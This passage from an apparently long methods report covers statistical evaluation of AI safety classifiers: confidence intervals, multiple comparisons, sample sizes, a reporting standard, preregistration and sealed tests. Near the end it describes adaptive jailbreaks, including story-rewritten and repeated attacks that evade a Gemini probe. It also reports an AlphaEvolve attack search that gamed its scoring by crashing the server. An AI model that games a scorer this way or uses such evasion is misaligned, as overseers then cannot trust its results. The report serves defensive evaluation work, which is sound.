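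The original winner appears in 63% of resamples of 100 seeds and is always selected when it appears. The runner-up is selected in another 23%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on two or three seeds per design. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem for the error bars in their charts by drawing from a smoothed distribution of the seeds' losses.

The bootstrap also keeps the test items fixed, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on new prompts. In the same charts, the error bars for probes reflect only variation between seeds, while those for prompted Gemini models reflect only variation between test items. Comparing their widths is therefore misleading.

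For the Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues combine the binomial variances of the test sets according to their weights. Applied to the published results, this method gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash's weighted error of 2.04%. More than half of the variance comes from the 812 long harmless prompts, of which Flash flagged about six. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts contribute almost nothing, even after allowing for clusters. Adding long harmless prompts would narrow the margin far more than adding jailbreaks.

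### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten guard models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average. Young applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests and so requires p < 0.0011. The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

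In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four models of equal ability. Uncorrected pairwise tests found at least one false difference in 19% of simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. The 19% is lower than the 26% expected from six independent tests because comparisons that share a model tend to produce false differences together.

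Mandujano Reyes then compared six real language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant without correction for multiple comparisons, and three with it. One of the three had a p-value of 0.0034 under a second reasonable method, just above the cut-off of 0.0033. The choice of statistical test is therefore another analysis decision that can change a borderline result. These corrections also don't remove selection bias, so an interval around the highest of many scores will still be centred too high.

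### Cross-validation intervals

Researchers who use five-fold cross-validation often compute an interval from the five fold scores as

mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the folds)/√5

Roth tested this on about 1,800 tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier. For each dataset, Roth held out half of the rows, computed the nominal 95% interval on the other half, and checked whether it contained the AUROC on the held-out half. It did only 55% of the time.

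The formula treats the folds as independent, but any two of the five classifiers share most of their training data. It also uses a multiplier of 1.96, but the correct multiplier for five scores is 2.78. Correcting the multiplier raised coverage to 70%. Leaving out the division by √5 raised it to about 87%, and Roth recommends this wider interval.

The 55% probably exaggerates the problem, because the AUROC on the held-out rows is also an estimate. If the two halves of the data are equally noisy, an interval of exactly the right width for the true AUROC would contain the other half's estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, Roth's recommended interval is wide enough and the usual one is still much too narrow. The folds overlap in the same way when a developer cross-validates a safety probe.

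### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar items

The right interval also depends on what the accuracy figure is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact items in a test set, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in it.

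A released guard model that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt has no sampling error in its benchmark accuracy. If it gets 1,530 of 1,700 prompts right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalized accuracy has a margin of about 1.4 points, assuming the prompts are independent. Someone choosing a guard for new traffic needs the generalized accuracy. If the guard's verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, benchmark accuracy is uncertain too. Repeating each prompt many times removes that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from which prompts the test set happens to contain.

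The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without a clear difference on the wider set of similar items.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability p that model j gets item i right follows

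log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ − bᵢ

where aⱼ is the ability of the model and bᵢ is the difficulty of the item. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, and it learns about each item from all the models tested on it. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The method needs more assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, though researchers can check some of them against the data.

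The estimated difficulties can also reveal faulty items. The fitted model separates variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions in one task than in the other.

A researcher could extend the formula to safety classifiers by adding terms for the seed and for each item's cluster. The item term must stay in the statistical model. When Mandujano Reyes included only the subject area of each question, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, and adding the item term reduced it to 1.30. Even with the added terms, the result would not apply to attacks unlike anything in the test set, because generalized accuracy refers only to items similar to those tested.

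### Detecting a one-point difference

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ = 0.01 between two fixed classifiers, with a 5% risk of a false finding if they are equally good. Let g be the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (g − δ²) / δ²

| Share of items that only one classifier gets right | Items needed |
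|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 18% (independent errors at about 90% accuracy) | 14,100 |

To compare two training methods, the researcher also needs enough seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is s, and the test set is so large that item noise is negligible, each method needs about

k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²

The table includes a small correction for estimating s from the same runs.

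| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds needed per method |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 6 |
| 1.08 points | 20 |

In practice, both kinds of noise are present, and their combined standard error must be no more than 1/2.8 = 0.36 points:

2s²/k + (g − δ²)/n ≤ (δ/2.8)²

With s = 0.5 points and g = 5%, ten seeds per method require about 6,400 items, and 20 seeds require about 4,900. With three seeds per method, no test set is large enough, because the seed noise alone exceeds the limit.

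These figures are for accuracy. Detecting a one-point difference in recall requires the same number of harmful items, and detecting a one-point difference in the false positive rate requires the same number of harmless ones. Clustering multiplies the total by the design effect, and correcting for multiple comparisons across all 45 pairs of ten guards roughly doubles it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered and paired confidence intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons.

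A test set of 1,700 independent items, about the size of WildGuardMix's, can reliably detect an accuracy difference of about 1.5 points between two classifiers if exactly one of them is right on 5% of the items. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting an accuracy difference of 0.08 points, the size of LLaDA-Guard's F1 lead over WildGuard, would take about 600,000 items.

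## A reporting and evaluation standard for safety classifiers

Readers of a published accuracy figure usually can't tell how many classifiers the developer trained, which data the developer used to choose between them, or how closely the test data resembled the training data. A reporting standard would require developers to disclose this information and run a few tests they often skip. Each of the standard's ten items prevents a particular error.

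1. State whether the figure describes the released weights, the average training run or the best of k runs. ARBITER ranked first on WildGuardMix by its three-run average but would have ranked third by what was apparently one of those runs.
2. Give the number of configurations tried, including checkpoints, prompts and abandoned runs, and name the data used to choose among them. Otherwise readers can't judge how much selection bias a score contains.
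3. Publish the score of every seed. Only one of Sandoval and Topcu's five guards passed the deployment test on the larger test set, and a paper that reported only that one would have described a success.
4. Tune the baselines with the same budget and the same selection data as the new method. Otherwise the method gets credit for the extra tuning.
5. Fix the threshold before scoring the test set. A threshold chosen with test labels fits those examples better than it will fit new ones.
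6. Report recall at a stated FPR, with counts and confidence intervals for both. The AgentDecept probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 19% of false claims at an FPR of 1%.
7. Test on whole datasets that played no part in training or tuning. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of office emails when it had trained on similar ones and 17.4% when it hadn't.
8. Search the training data for copies, paraphrases and translations of test items. Oblakov and colleagues' audit missed an overlap because the test set was a translation.
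9. Release the score and label of each test example. Other researchers can then apply a different threshold, run a paired test against their own classifier or find mislabelled prompts.
10. Keep one test set unused until the end and score it once. Results that the developer has already seen can influence the design.

If several labelling rules are defensible, the developer should report the result under each of them, as in a multiverse analysis.

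### Minimum requirements for probes and guard models

Only three of the items require extra training: more seeds, tuned baselines and tests on left-out datasets. For a probe, this training takes little compute once the developer has stored the activations. Kramár and colleagues saved the activations to disk, trained their probes on small machines and evaluated them on ordinary processors.

Activations can take up too much storage. If an activation vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations take up about 16 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens, and more than seven gigabytes for a single prompt of 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested on harmless prompts of about that length, and adding long prompts to the training data made training take 22 times the resources. Probes that read every layer need far more storage, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend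 recomputing the activations during training.

Each new seed for a guard model requires a full fine-tuning run, but a developer who makes claims only about the released weights doesn't need other seeds. A team that can train only once can therefore meet the standard if it claims nothing about its training method. The following minimums seem reasonable.

| Requirement | Activation probe | Large guard model |
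|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 20 | 1 for a claim about the released weights, 5 for a claim about the method |
| Baselines | Same search for every method, including a text classifier | Each rival's own template, with thresholds set on the same validation data |
| Unseen data | Leave out each dataset in turn | Leave out five datasets once |
| Harmless test prompts | 1,000 per source | 1,000 per source |
| Overlap audit | All training data | All fine-tuning data, plus test prompts written after the base model's release |
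| Log of configurations, per-example scores, final test | Required | Required |

A confidence interval from five seeds is half as wide as one from three. A regularised linear probe trained to convergence gives the same result for every seed, so its developer should resample the training data 20 times instead. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a measured false positive rate of 1% has an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is still wide but rules out a rate of 3%.

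A guard developer can sensibly add the five left-out datasets to the training data before release, but should disclose that the published figure was measured on a slightly different classifier from the one released.

### The standard applied to one published study

The study of Gemini probes by Kramár and colleagues is unusually well documented, which makes it possible to check every item.

| Item | Met? | Reason |
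|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Yes | Best of 100 seeds for most probes, one fixed classifier for each prompted Gemini model |
| Number of configurations | Partly | Gives the seeds, about 2,500 AlphaEvolve designs and nine prompts, but not the search behind the learning rate and other fixed settings |
| All seeds | Partly | Median, chosen and lowest test losses for ten designs |
| Equal tuning | No | Automated search for one design, settings unsuited to the linear probe |
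| Frozen threshold | Mostly | Set on validation data for single probes, unclear for cascades |
| Recall at a stated FPR | Partly | Gives both rates, but at a different FPR for each classifier and without intervals for each test set |
| Unseen datasets | Mostly | Four of nine test sets contain a type of prompt absent from the probes' training and validation data |
| Overlap audit | Partly | Thorough for long attacks, but no search for paraphrases described |
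| Per-example scores | No | Gives only rates |
| Final test used once | No | Test results influenced which probe the researchers studied further |

Many of these gaps are visible only because the researchers disclosed so much. For example, they reported the weak linear baseline and published results under both sets of error weights. Their seed table also includes a case where choosing the best seed on validation data made the test loss worse by 0.003. The largest improvement for any design was 0.031.

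In the overlap audit, 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts matched requests in the short training data, so the researchers removed them. Without this filter, 80% of the long attacks would have contained a request from the probes' training data.

Per-example scores would help resolve a discrepancy in the test set sizes. A miss rate must equal a whole number of missed prompts divided by the size of the set. The paper lists 918 short attacks, but the published miss rate of 8.58% is impossible with that many, since 78/918 is 8.50% and 79/918 is 8.61%. A set of 431 prompts could produce it (37/431). The published miss rates for two other attack sets are also impossible with their listed sizes, and the paper's list omits two harmless sets.

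| Test set | Listed size | Smallest size that fits the published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 918 | 431 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 320 | 259 |
| Long attacks | 1,718 | 231 |
| Short harmless security questions | Not listed | 149 |
| Multi-turn harmless security conversations | Not listed | 61 |

The smaller sizes fit the results for every classifier in the main table except the probe trained on long prompts. If the smaller sizes are correct, the results are less certain than the listed sizes suggest. The selected probe's 11.48% flag rate on harmless security conversations would mean 7 of 61, with an interval of about 5% to 22%. The margin for sweeping a threshold over the short attacks would rise from the 4.5 points calculated earlier to 6.5.

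Other details are unclear. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that they compared the nine prompts on test data and in another that they used training data. In the main text, they report that their best cascade sends 8% of queries to Gemini, but in an appendix they give the figure as about 3%.

They also used the test results when choosing a probe for further experiments. A variant with MultiMax scoring had a lower test error (2.50% compared with 2.64%), but they rejected it because its error bars were much wider. This probably didn't inflate their headline result, since they chose the probe with the higher error, but a final test set would have removed the doubt.

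### Preregistration

Outsiders normally can't check that a developer fixed the threshold in advance or used the final test set only once. Preregistration provides a partial check. Before scoring the test set, the developer deposits a dated plan in a public registry that doesn't allow later edits. A plan for a new deception probe might contain these rules:

- Train 20 seeds at each of three layers and keep the probe with the highest validation AUROC.
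- Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of 3,000 harmless validation examples.
- Count evasive replies as deceptive.
- Use average recall on five left-out datasets as the main result.
- Call the probe better than the baseline only if the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero.

The developer may still depart from the plan but has to report the change and the reason for it. This prevents the problem of forking paths, but it does not make up for a poor dataset.

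Preregistration is also weak when the test set is a public benchmark, because the developer may have scored the classifier on it before writing the plan. It works much better with prompts collected after the plan was written, or with data the developer has never had access to.

### Sealed tests held by a third party

In a sealed test, a third party keeps the prompts and labels secret, runs each submitted classifier and publishes the score. The developer can't train on the test items or tune a threshold to them.

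NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that others cannot access, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

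The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video events rather than safety classifiers, with language tasks to follow, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST warns that results on so few datasets shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. Still, a company or government agency with a confidential collection of harmful prompts could offer it as a dataset, since NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information.

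Guard models suit this arrangement better than probes. The host can run a guard on its own, but a probe needs the activations of a particular language model. If that model's weights are private, the company must either give them to the host or run the test prompts on its own servers. If the company runs the prompts, the test set stays sealed only if someone can verify that the company doesn't keep them.

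A sealed test can also leak through its scores if developers enter repeatedly, as the research on leaderboards showed. The host should therefore limit the number of entries or report scores only in coarse steps. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding labelling errors. The host could publish part of the test set each year and replace it with new prompts, which would also keep the test up to date with new attacks.

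### What outside reviewers learn from unpublished evidence

Some evidence about a classifier, such as attacks it missed in live traffic, can't go into a public paper or a shared test. A company can show this evidence to an outside reviewer instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI, has done several such reviews for Anthropic. Those reviews concern arguments about catastrophic risk rather than classifier accuracy, but a review of a classifier could work the same way.

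Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026 and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic without altering any conclusions.

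METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive non-public data, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier review of the February 2026 report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

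A reviewer of a safety classifier should see the full log of training runs, the score of every test example and a sample of known misses. The company may need to redact dangerous details, but the reviewer should be free to say that it did and whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

### Existing guidance

None of the existing guidance was written for safety classifiers, although parts of it apply to them. The closest US government document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. Its centre for AI standards has since released other drafts, including one on how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which *Towards Best Practices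 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment in November.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's practices. The draft advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, to quantify uncertainty and to qualify their claims. It identifies two sources of random variation, the model's outputs and the choice of test items. Those two make sense for a finished model, but the draft omits variation from retraining, so a developer could follow the advice and still mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

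The Princeton researchers want repeated runs of the same trained model to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task themselves. For a guard that writes out its reasoning, it would be useful to repeat the training as well.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators in July 2026, building on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators who refine a test over several rounds document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. This is close to the requirement to log every configuration. It also recommends power analysis to assess the number of test items, and private test questions to reduce contamination.

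But the Network's guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Developers of safety classifiers need help with all of these.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present *Evaluation Cards*, a system that collects published results and flags missing information. They applied it to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the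 time.

These details concern how an evaluator runs a finished model. An evaluation card for safety classifiers would need extra fields for the training seeds, the number of configurations tried and the data used to choose among them. The card still couldn't replace preregistration. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to preregistration systems, because published results contain little evidence of them.

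The REFORMS checklist (Kapoor et al., 2024) comes closest to covering the training process. Its 32 items for scientists who use machine learning include questions about data leakage, model selection, baselines and uncertainty. Because it applies to every scientific field, it doesn't specify a number of seeds or a target FPR. A developer could use REFORMS for the general questions and add requirements specific to safety classifiers.

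### Objections to the standard

The standard may be too expensive for small teams. Collecting and labelling the data often costs more than computing. Five unseen datasets, each with 1,000 harmless and 300 harmful prompts, would contain 6,500 prompts in total, and labelling them at two minutes each would take about 220 hours. Shared sealed tests would spread this work across many developers. Teams that can't use a shared test could test on fewer datasets and make a narrower claim.

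Publishing the test data could also be dangerous. Prompts about biological weapons or cyberattacks may contain harmful information, and readers could reuse the attacks that a classifier missed. Developers can instead release scores and labels under anonymous identifiers, without the prompts. Others can then still recompute recall, intervals and paired comparisons, and reviewers can check the prompts in private, but the public can't search for labelling errors or duplicates.

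A team trying a new kind of probe often doesn't know which layer, prompt or metric will matter, so a detailed plan would be mostly guesswork and could slow the work down. Such a paper should be free to skip preregistration and the final test, as long as it describes its results as exploratory and reports the number of configurations tried and the score of every seed. The full standard should apply when a developer claims that one classifier is better than another or good enough to deploy.

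Even exploratory papers need a log, but researchers shouldn't have to write it by hand. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists of this kind have rarely caught on because they duplicate work. A training script can record the data version, settings, seed and scores of every run automatically, including runs that an AI agent starts.

The most serious objection is that accuracy on a fixed test set matters little against attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

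They also found that an attacker didn't need to learn from its failures. Over ten turns, repeating the first attempt worked better than adjusting the attack in response to feedback. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability m, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − m)^T

The improved attack prompt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally easy, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time, and halving the success rate per attempt to 13% would reduce that figure to 75%. Some requests are harder than others, so the true figures would be lower, but a persistent attacker would still often succeed. A developer therefore shouldn't present recall on a fixed test set as a measure of security.

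Static accuracy is still useful for other purposes. The false positive rate determines how often the classifier interferes with ordinary users, who aren't trying to evade it. Many people who misuse AI systems will make only one or two simple attempts. An attacker who needs ten attempts may trigger several flags, which gives the company a chance to suspend the account.

Adaptive tests need reporting rules too, because their results also depend on tuning. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to raise the attack prompt's success rate from 20% to 26%. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes scored well by writing prompts so long that they crashed the server, because missing responses counted as successes. The researchers then changed the rule to count them as failures.

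Developers who attack their own classifier also have an incentive to search less rather than more, because a thorough search for attacks makes the classifier look worse. They can report high robustness by not searching very hard. Reports of adaptive tests should therefore state how many attack methods the testers tried, how many attempts they made per request and how they counted a success.
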